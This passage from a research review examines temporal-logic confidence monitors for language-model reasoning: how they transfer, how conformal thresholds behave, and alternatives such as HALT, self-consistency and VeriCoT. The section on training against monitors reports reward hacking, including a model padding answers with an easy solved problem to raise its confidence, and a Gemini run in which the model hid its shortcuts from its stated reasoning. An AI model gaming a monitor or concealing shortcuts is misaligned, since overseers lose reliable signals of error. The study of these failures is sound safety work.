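When a monitor is transferred from another task, its AUROC hardly changes, but its Brier score roughly doubles on MLQA and TruthfulQA. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in accuracy between the tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model answered 86 of 817 questions correctly. A monitor that always returned that rate would have a Brier score of 0.094, less than half the transferred monitor's score. On MLQA, the transferred monitor does worse than the 0.25 a monitor would score by always returning 0.5.

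Calibration learned on one set of questions can still be better than none when applied to another. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, such a correction lowered the ECE by an average of 13.88 points and raised the AUROC by only 0.24 points. This is compatible with the results above, because raw confidence scores can be so far off that even a poorly matched correction improves them. The benefit shrank as the question sets became less alike.

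Ranking also has limits, which appear when the kind of task changes. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-number profile of token uncertainty. It includes several quantities used in temporal-logic monitors, such as the minimum, the slope and the average at different points in the trace. With labels from the test benchmark, the profile's AUROC averaged 0.789 over five mathematics benchmarks. The average did not fall when they held out each benchmark in turn and trained on the others (0.799). Their complete method also asks the model to repeat its answer after reading its finished trace, and this signal transferred poorly from mathematics to other subjects.

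The relationship between confidence and correctness can even reverse from one task to another. Yu, Jiang and colleagues found that mean log-probability for Ministral-3-14B had an AUROC of about 0.65 on olympiad problems but 0.306 on date questions from BBH, where wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the monitor would need the opposite formula. The sample included only 31 wrong answers, but an AUROC this far below 0.5 is unlikely to be chance.

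*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar limit for a classifier based on features of the reasoning that models wrote while judging their own confidence. When the classifier was transferred between two mathematics benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other, but it was at chance between calculation and factual recall. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that uses a model's internal states, and also found transfer between similar datasets but no stable benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics. Neither method uses temporal logic, so these results only suggest where STL formulas might fail. Trace length, as described earlier, also lost accuracy outside the benchmark where it worked best.

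### How much do the thresholds vary?

Mao and colleagues added the hypernetwork because parameters varied between individual questions. Confidence thresholds and limits on change varied most, but the researchers show this variation only in graphs. Their table of parameter variation compares folds of the same benchmark, which gives a useful baseline for how much the parameters vary when the task stays the same.

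| Parameter | Smallest average difference between folds | Largest average difference between folds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Limit on change between steps | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Time window | 0.20 | 6.5 |

Thresholds fitted to different samples of the same task are fairly close, but time windows are sometimes less stable. The largest difference in time windows is 6.5, for Qwen3 on BBH. If the unit is a reasoning step, a formula about the end of a trace could cover quite different stretches of text depending on the sample.

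Formulas with different parameters can perform similarly. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report two formulas for naval surveillance data that both require x to be low at some point and y to stay high for some period. One checks x at steps 25 to 26 and the other at steps 55 to 60, yet their misclassification rates on the deployment data were similar, at 0.07 and 0.05. Showing that thresholds need adapting requires measuring how accuracy changes when they stay fixed.

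Mao and colleagues compared whole benchmarks and found that question similarity doesn't explain the variation in parameters. BBH questions had an average similarity of 0.767 by a sentence-embedding measure, compared with 0.276 for CLadder, yet the parameters varied more on BBH. But with averages for only four benchmarks, other differences between them could hide a real relationship. A better test would check whether more similar pairs of questions within one benchmark have closer thresholds. Even then, some of the variation would probably be noise from fitting thresholds to single traces.

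### What about other models?

Neither STL study applies a formula mined on one model to another model. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues mined each model's formulas separately, and the overlap figures compare tasks within one model. The same kind of asymmetry appeared in all three models, which shows that the procedure gives similar results when repeated but doesn't show that a finished monitor would work on a different model. Both studies also cover only small open models and questions with a fixed set of answers.

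Yu, Jiang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They trained their uncertainty profile on five of six reasoning models and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC was 0.759, compared with 0.789 when the training data came from the test model. Their repeated-answer signal improved with transfer within the Qwen3 family but lost accuracy on Ministral and the newer Qwen3.5.

Fixed rules may transfer less well, since almost no trace from a distilled reasoning model satisfied Zhao's rule that entropy must never rise. A monitor may also fail on a new version of the same model. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a confidence estimator that reads internal states transferred well between most stages of a model's training, but less consistently to later versions trained to reason explicitly about confidence.

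### What do new labels buy?

The easiest repair is to correct the offset. A sample of 100 labelled SciQ answers would be enough to estimate Qwen3's accuracy, which is about 97.5%, to within roughly 3 percentage points. Shifting every probability to match would cut the ECE of the borrowed BBH formulas from 0.506 to about 0.01 or 0.02, but the AUROC would stay at 0.502. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues recalibrated their untrained risk score, its average Brier score fell from 0.182 to 0.154 and its AUROC stayed at 0.772.

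Improving the ranking requires refitting the features or thresholds, which takes more labels. When Xu and colleagues used 5% of their data for this, their method matched the best competing method on the Brier score, but its AUROC was less stable. With 20% or more, it was best on both measures. On TruthfulQA, 5% is about 41 questions, of which only about four would have right answers, so the method has very few right answers to learn from. A monitor for a highly accurate model has the opposite problem, because a small sample contains few errors to learn from.

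Some changes are visible without labels. The 0.15 drop in confidence in the example at the start of this section would show up in any batch of new traces. Lowering the threshold would keep the flagged share the same, but it would be a mistake if confidence had fallen because the model was making more errors. Only labelled answers can show whether this is the case, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that collecting them for every new setting can be costly.

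### Guarantees that depend on familiar data

Conformal prediction turns a set of labelled examples into a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For example, to catch at least 90% of wrong answers, one could collect 49 traces with wrong answers and sort them by robustness score, lowest first. The threshold is the 45th score, and the monitor flags any new trace that scores at or below it. If the next trace with a wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 49, it is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined order, so the monitor has at least a 45 in 50 (90%) chance of flagging it.

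The general rule for n examples and an allowed miss rate α is to take the score in position k:

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples together wouldn't change their joint probability. It holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the formula is poor.

A poor monitor meets the guarantee by flagging nearly everything. Suppose the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The full STL monitor had an AUROC of 0.519 for Llama on CLadder, and at that level, catching 90% of wrong answers means also flagging 89% of right ones. At 0.836, the full monitor's highest AUROC in *Confidence over Time*, it means flagging 46% of right answers. Kapoor and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off in a simulated driving task. When they replaced a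 threshold that balanced both kinds of error with a conformal one, the share of events detected rose from 0.83 to 0.93, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 0.87 to 0.79.

A change of task can break exchangeability. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.778 catches 90% of wrong answers on the original task. If confidence in wrong answers is 0.15 higher on a new task, the same threshold catches only 41%. Mixing several tasks in the calibration data doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee covers the mixture as a whole. The monitor could catch 98% of errors on one task and 82% on another and still average 90%.

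Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to some changes in the data. They weight each calibration trajectory by how common it is in deployment relative to training, so that the familiar examples most like the new ones count most. Their weights cost some precision. The effective sample size is:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 10 of 100 examples each have a weight of 10 and the other 90 each have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 12.

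The larger obstacle for reasoning traces is the assumption that the chance of each label, given the trajectory, stays the same. The assumption is reasonable in Wang and colleagues' setting, where a robot's path either stays inside a boundary or doesn't. It fails for confidence trajectories because whether an answer is right also depends on the question. A trace with 0.9 confidence throughout may usually be right on easy arithmetic and usually wrong on olympiad problems, and reweighting the trajectories can't correct for that difference.

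*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this by weighting examples according to the meaning of their prompts. On a benchmark derived from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this improved coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer. The method needs enough unlabelled prompts from the new task to estimate how they differ from the original ones. Yu, Jiang and colleagues found that conformal control of their own monitor's error rate worked on familiar data but failed when the domain changed. The variants designed to withstand such a change accepted almost no answers.

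## What happens when a model is trained against the monitor?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model against an STL confidence monitor. Mao and colleagues apply their formulas to traces from models that have finished training, and don't use the scores to train them further. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reward models for simpler measures of confidence. In most of them, accuracy improves at first and then falls while confidence keeps rising. Results are better when the reward also depends on whether the answers match labels.

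### Confidence can rise while the answers stay the same

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over every token j.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, the top probability rises to 0.87, but the most likely token stays the same. If this happened at every position, a model that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) would produce the same text, with the same mistakes.

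Rescaling the model's logits could still change a monitor's verdict. Take the five-step trace from earlier, (0.92, 0.88, 0.61, 0.85, 0.90), and treat each step as a single token with only one rival. Doubling the logits turns the trace into (0.99, 0.98, 0.71, 0.97, 0.99). The trace now passes "always at least 0.7", because its score rises from −0.09 to +0.01. The largest drop is still 0.27, so "never drops by more than 0.2" still flags it. Any further training can rescale the logits, so thresholds need refitting afterwards even if the training had nothing to do with the monitor.

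Refitting may not be enough, because rescaling can change which tokens look most certain. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and a single alternative at 0.4, while another has 0.5 and fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. Doubling the logits raises the first to 0.69 and the second to 0.98. This reverses their order, so the AUROC can change too.

A model's confidence is only weakly related to whether its answer is right, because it depends on what the model has already written. Welch, Konuk and Smith studied this in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), using models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches, but the model's confidence in "3 inches" rises sharply as its reasoning converges on that answer. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made the probability of the answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement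 among ten sampled answers remained a reliable signal of correctness.

Knowing the right answer doesn't fully solve this problem. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, measured how probable the known right answer was after each trace. As traces got longer, this probability differed less between traces that ended in right answers and traces that ended in wrong ones.

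### Selecting traces is gentler than training on them

Choosing among samples by score doesn't change the model. If a program keeps the highest-scoring of 16 traces, no trace can become more than 16 times as likely, so text that the model would almost never write stays rare. Selection can still favour confident errors, and Fu and colleagues gave this as the reason why filtering by confidence sometimes lowered accuracy.

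Ordinary training can shift confidence as a side effect. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and rewarded only correctness. The model was right 63% of the time, but its confidence, measured as the average probability of its answer tokens, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. If all of that error was overconfidence, its confidence averaged about 0.99 across questions.

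A threshold of 0.9 would let nearly all of these answers through, although the AUROC was still 0.72. After similar training on mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.52. The paper doesn't report the AUROC before training, so it is unclear how much of the problem the training caused. Other kinds of training can also make a monitor useless. For example, almost no trace from a distilled model satisfied Zhao's rule that entropy must never rise.

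Making the monitor's score the reward puts far more pressure on it. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. Rewarding the exact robustness of "always at least 0.7" would therefore be the same as rewarding that of "always at least 0.9", because the two scores differ only by a constant. With either threshold, the trace with the highest minimum confidence gets the highest reward, and raising that minimum keeps increasing the reward even after the threshold is met.

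### What happens when confidence is the reward?

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses GRPO with confidence as the only reward. Its measure, self-certainty, is high when the next-token distribution is far from uniform. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, it is the average over the trace of:

−(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| × p(v)), summed over every token v.

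In the three-token example above, doubling the logits raises self-certainty from 0.31 to 1.04 without changing the most likely token. Rewarding self-certainty still improved the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
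| Reward for right answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward for self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

When a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the average confidence. Responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training supplied the confidence values itself.

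An STL monitor would be vulnerable to this trick if it used formulas such as "eventually confident" or "high confidence at the end", because an easy problem at the end helps to satisfy both. "Always at least 0.7" would be safer, since padding can't raise the trace's minimum confidence.

Intuitor also provides the best evidence that a confidence signal can stay informative when used as a reward. After training, self-certainty separated right MATH500 answers from wrong ones better than it did in a model rewarded for right answers. But when Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty directly, by following its gradient instead of comparing sampled answers, the model's performance collapsed. Smooth versions of STL robustness would also be easy to maximise this way.

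### Why do the gains fade?

Longer runs and other models gave worse results. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded self-certainty or low entropy in three small base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B, they also counted correct MATH500 answers that were not in the required format.

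| Updates | Right, in the required format | Right, in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The paper reports 235 right answers after 40 updates, but its breakdown adds to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the two totals appear to be swapped.

Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer, falling in frequency from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates in Qwen3-1.7B. Confidence tends to drop at these words, so a model that stops using them may satisfy "never a sharp drop" because it no longer questions its work. The decline wasn't universal, though. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training, kept improving.

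He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Their clearest case rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own samples. If the majority answer has probability p, the most that one round of training can raise it to is:

p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

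Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer's probability can rise from 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97 over three updates. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the model becomes just as sure of a majority answer that is wrong.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for high token probabilities. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. Two of the other three problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. However, training on problems the model mostly got wrong also corrected its answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.

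In larger runs, every confidence reward they tested eventually failed. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The way it failed depended on the reward:

- Multiplying token probabilities led to very short answers.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more gradually.

Training against an "always" formula, which already favours short traces, would probably push a model towards short answers too. Formulas that average over steps would be easier to game by repeating steps.

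*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports the sharpening account. Training a model on its own majority answers soon made it worse, but removing the wrong majority answers from the training signal, which requires labels, kept it stable.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme failures in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. In Intuitor runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. They also tried rewarding only part of each trace, chosen by token certainty. Rewarding the most certain tenth of tokens produced quick gains that later faded, while rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the gain and ended at about 60% accuracy. Rewarding the least certain tenth is the closest existing test of an "always" formula, which also depends on the weakest part of the trace. The result suggests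 that such a reward might fail more slowly than one based on an average.

The paper's own method rewards a trace only if it beats most of the others at several levels of certainty. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% before training to 39.2% at the end, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor at its best point. A careful design can therefore at least delay the decline.

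### Rewarding a falling trend in entropy

Entropy Trend Reward, from *ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is the reward most like a temporal-logic monitor. It rewards uncertainty that falls along the trace, but only if the final answer is right. It is meant to shorten traces, not to detect errors.

The method cuts a trace into T steps at blank lines and computes the next-token entropy H(t) for each one. Rewarding the sum of the falls would ignore the path, because the sum is just the first entropy minus the last. The method therefore keeps a running trend S and adds up its values:

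S(t) = γS(t − 1) + H(t − 1) − H(t), with S(1) = 0

R = S(2) + S(3) + … + S(T)

The number γ, set to 0.9, controls how long earlier changes keep counting. A wrong answer gets a total reward of −1, and a right one gets 1 + λR, where λ sets the weight of the trend. The following invented traces all have the same total fall in entropy:

| Trace | Entropy at each step | Largest rise | R |
|---|---|---|---|
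| Steady fall | 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | None | 1.95 |
| Early fall, then a spike | 1.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.35 |
| Late fall | 1.2, 1.4, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

The trace with the largest rise gets the highest reward, although it would fail Zhao's rule. Rearranging the sum shows why:

R = Σ γ^(T − t) × (H(1) − H(t)), summed from t = 2 to T.

The reward measures how far uncertainty in the later steps falls below uncertainty in the first step. A trace can therefore score well by becoming certain early or by starting out very uncertain.

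According to the paper, further steps bring no extra reward once the model is confident, but under its formula they can. If the trace with the steady fall had a fifth step at 0.2, its reward would rise from 1.95 to 2.76. Traces did become much shorter in practice, probably because those with a strong downward trend were already shorter before training.

Training raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model on four benchmarks from 58.1% to 68.0% and shortened its average response from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800. Without the correctness condition, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on all three mathematics benchmarks, and on AMC problems it dropped from 80.0% to 65.0%. Applying the reward to single tokens instead of steps lowered average accuracy to 56.3%.

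Training did change the shape of the traces. Before training, the rank correlation between step number and entropy was positive or near zero. After training, it was negative, so entropy tended to fall from step to step.

Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether the shape of the entropy curve still predicts errors after training. The reward doesn't encourage rising entropy in wrong answers, because every wrong answer gets −1 whatever its shape. Habits learned on right answers may spread to wrong ones. Suppose entropy falls in 80% of right traces and 50% of wrong ones before training, and in 98% and 95% afterwards. The AUROC of a monitor that only checks for a fall would drop from 0.65 to 0.52, even if the model had become more accurate.

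The opposite is also possible, since self-certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones after Intuitor's training. Settling the question would require comparing the model's labelled answers from before and after training, at similar trace lengths because the traces became so much shorter.

### Can wording alone move confidence?

A model trained to look confident might change its phrasing instead of its reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for phrases that go with high or low confidence in the final answer. The study used seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and fitted a regression that predicts confidence from the words in the trace.

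Counterintuitively, phrases containing "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps" often went with higher confidence, while "let check" and "subtract" went with lower confidence. (The analysis dropped some common words, so "let check" probably stands for "let me check".) The researchers then told the models either to use or to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, avoid phrases | ECE, use phrases |
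|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

The paper concludes that the phrases causally affect confidence. But in five of the seven models, calibration error fell both when the model had to avoid the phrases and when it had to use them, which suggests that much of the effect came from the added instruction. Accuracy also changed, with Phi-4 mini's falling from 66.0% to 24.5% when it had to use the phrases. The experiment shows that changing the prompt can shift calibration considerably, but it is weak evidence that particular phrases are responsible.

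### Rewards that penalize confident errors

Labels can prevent a model from earning rewards through confidence alone. In Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, the model states its confidence q as a number after its answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

| Answer | Reward at 0.9 confidence | Reward at 0.1 confidence |
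|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong | −0.81 | −0.01 |

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so honest confidence gets the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best to report a confidence of q = p, and its expected reward is then p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood as its confidence.

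Some proper scoring rules don't work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.19, which is less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would receive.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 when the model stated its confidence. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training. The benefit partly carried over to six other datasets, where the average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for ordinary training.

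These results concern a number the model writes, not its token probabilities. An STL monitor's probability σ(αρ + β) could replace q, but no one appears to have tried this. The substitution would be riskier because token probabilities also determine what the model writes, whereas a stated number can change without affecting the reasoning before it.

Calibration rewards can also fail. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-3B kept stating a confidence of 10 out of 100 while its written analysis expressed high confidence. The model had probably misread the scale as 0 to 10. Under a Brier penalty, stating 0.1 gets a higher average reward than stating 1.0 when the model is right less than 55% of the time, so training could reinforce the mistake. The same mismatch occurred when the reward was for correctness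 alone, so the calibration term failed to correct the problem rather than causing it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google described a related accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

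Training against a confidence monitor could similarly remove the warning sign and leave the problem in place. But the cases differ because Google's penalty acted on words, while a confidence reward acts on probabilities. A model that takes a shortcut can also leave it out of its stated reasoning, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake may have nothing to omit. Sharpening the model's probabilities could be enough to stop confidence from indicating errors. Research on monitor evasion finds that training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection without fixing the behaviour.

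### Keeping the monitor out of training

The safest policy is to train the model on labelled answers and use the monitor only to check the result. This gives up an easily obtained training signal, but that signal is least reliable on questions without labels, where it would be most useful. A separate monitor can also work well. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to judge an ordinary model's finished answers. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence, although a version of RLCR with extra preparation also reached 0.78.

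Leaving the monitor out of the reward does not fully keep it out of training. If developers save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best monitor score, they are still selecting for that score. The pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but it can favour a version that is merely more confident.

The monitor needs to be retested after every update to the model, because ordinary training can shift confidence too. The test should use labelled questions that neither the model nor the monitor was trained on. If the AUROC has not fallen, refitting the thresholds and the conversion to probabilities may be enough. If it has fallen, the formulas may no longer work. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each version of the model, the standard error of the difference in AUROC is at most about 0.026, so a fall of 0.05 would be just detectable.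 Many of the STL monitor's published gains over mean confidence are smaller than that, so the monitor could lose its entire advantage without a test of this size detecting it.

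## When is such a monitor a better choice than the alternatives?

A temporal-logic monitor is most useful to someone who can generate only one trace per question, can read the model's token probabilities, has labelled answers from the same kind of task and wants a fixed rule behind every flag. If ranking answers well matters more than explaining the ranking, repeated sampling is usually better, and a neural network may be too. None of these methods reliably catches an error that the model makes confidently every time, because that requires checking the argument itself.

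### A neural network that reads the same signal

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small neural network to detect faulty responses from token probabilities alone. For each token, the network receives 20 log-probabilities, covering the chosen token and its most likely alternatives, and five numbers computed from them, such as the entropy of the alternatives. The network reads the sequence in both directions, averages its internal state over the 15% of positions where that state is strongest, and returns the probability that the response is faulty.

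The detector was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, summarising, question answering and describing data. The test also covered six kinds of task absent from the training data, including mathematics and logic. Results are in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound responses. The F1 for each class is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's predictions of that class that are correct and the share of the class's members that it finds.

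| Detector | Input | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Summary statistics of the response | 0.430 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the classes | None | 0.507 |
| HALT | One log-probability per token | 0.593 |
| HALT, reading forwards only | 20 log-probabilities per token | 0.600 |
| HALT, complete | 20 log-probabilities per token | 0.670 |

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that the order of the probabilities carries information that summaries discard. The gap between the network and the logistic regression probably overstates how much order matters. The logistic regression did worse than random guessing, which suggests that it put nearly every response in one class. The network also had far more detailed input, so the gap reflects the extra detail as well as the order.

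On some tasks, a single number did better than the HALT network or nearly as well. For code, the average entropy of the alternatives scored 0.667, compared with 0.477 for HALT. For mathematics, the average change in a two-way entropy (the chosen token against its strongest rival) scored 0.670, compared with 0.727 for HALT. An average change equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, so as defined, this second score depends only on the two ends of the response and its length.

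Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so HALT uses information beyond length. But the test responses were short, averaging between 28 and 246 words depending on the task, and most came from models other than Llama 3.1 8B, which Shapiro and colleagues used to compute the probabilities. The result may not hold for a model's own trace of several thousand tokens.

HALT transfers poorly between models. The score of the detector trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.670 to 0.540 on Qwen's, and the score of the one trained on Qwen's fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's, which is no better than random guessing. Retraining takes 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor, which is a smaller obstacle than collecting tens of thousands of labels for a new kind of task.

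No one appears to have compared HALT with STL formulas on the same answers, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using a readable formula. HALT's network still clearly beat guessing when given only one log-probability per token, the same information an STL monitor uses. Someone with plenty of labels and no need for explanations has good reason to try HALT first. With few labels, DeepConf's lowest window or the entropy at the last step is a more sensible starting point.

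### Asking the model several times

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question, takes the most common one and uses the share of samples that agree with it as its confidence. It needs only the text of the answers, not token probabilities or labels, but eight samples take roughly eight times as much compute as one.

Voting works when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote among eight samples is right about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, the vote is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

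Althoubi measured how often a model's errors coincide. If n of the samples for a question are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong samples match is:

C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a.

If six samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 18, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Two Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes within the same model. Reasoning raised C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

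Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The remaining wrong answers were more likely to match, but this could mislead a vote on fewer questions.

Agreement is still a strong signal. On MATH-500, its AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.956 for the two Qwen3 models, and between 0.805 and 0.893 on the other benchmarks. Trace length had an average AUROC of about 0.87 on MATH-500 across all the models, so the seven extra traces improved AUROC by less than 0.1 over counting tokens.

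Agreement between samples can't flag an error that all the samples share. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues on a related measure, the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors on which the samples differed and 0.46 for errors on which they all agreed. A confidence monitor might help with shared errors if the traces contain hesitation that the final answers don't, but no STL study has tested this.

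Weighting votes by confidence doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model set-ups and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote gave the same result as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. None of the methods used STL scores, but these would have to be much better than the signals tested to change many votes.

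Sampling is more accurate only on some tasks. Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with SelfCheckGPT, which checks a response for consistency with 20 further samples. SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUROC on conversational questions (0.91 against 0.65) and summaries (0.68 against 0.59), while HALT scored higher on questions about a given passage (0.90 against 0.65).

Sampling at every step takes even more computation. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* draws ten continuations of up to 200 tokens at as many as 20 steps, so one trace can require 40,000 extra tokens. The paper compared this sampling measure with token probabilities and with a measure based partly on internal states, and found that the three gave quite different results on the same traces. Replacing one with another would probably change which answers a monitor flags.

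Another alternative is to ask the model how sure it is after each step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested whether stated confidence drops at the first error, and concluded that models fail to monitor themselves this way.

### Checking the argument

VeriCoT, from Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, tests whether each step follows from what came before. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver, which is a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, then looks for one of three outcomes:

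- The step follows from the established statements, so it passes.
- The step contradicts them, so it fails.
- The step is compatible with them but doesn't follow. The language model then looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense, and the solver tries again.

In the VeriCoT paper's example, a trace contains the steps "Charlie was born in 2005" and "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023". The second follows from the first only after the program adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. An age of at most 15 is compatible with an age of at most 18, so a step saying "at most 15" would not contradict this premise, although the paper claims it would. That step doesn't follow either, so under VeriCoT's own definitions it is ungrounded. It fails the check under either label, however confident the model was.

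Such a check could also catch the Gaokao error described earlier, where a model stated with 0.99 confidence that "x > −9" was sufficient for an acute angle. A solver given the definition of an acute angle would return x = 4 as a counterexample. But if the translation omitted the requirement that the angle be greater than zero, the solver would confirm the mistake. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues call this result a "confidently wrong certificate" in *SoK*, their September 2026 survey of formal methods for fact-checking.

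Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last two columns of the table follow from their published rates if every trace that doesn't pass counts as flagged.

| Dataset | Traces that pass | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy overall | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 94% | 76% | 89% | 44% |
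| BioASQ | 25% | 84% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| SARA | 15% | 87% | 80% | 90% | 83% |

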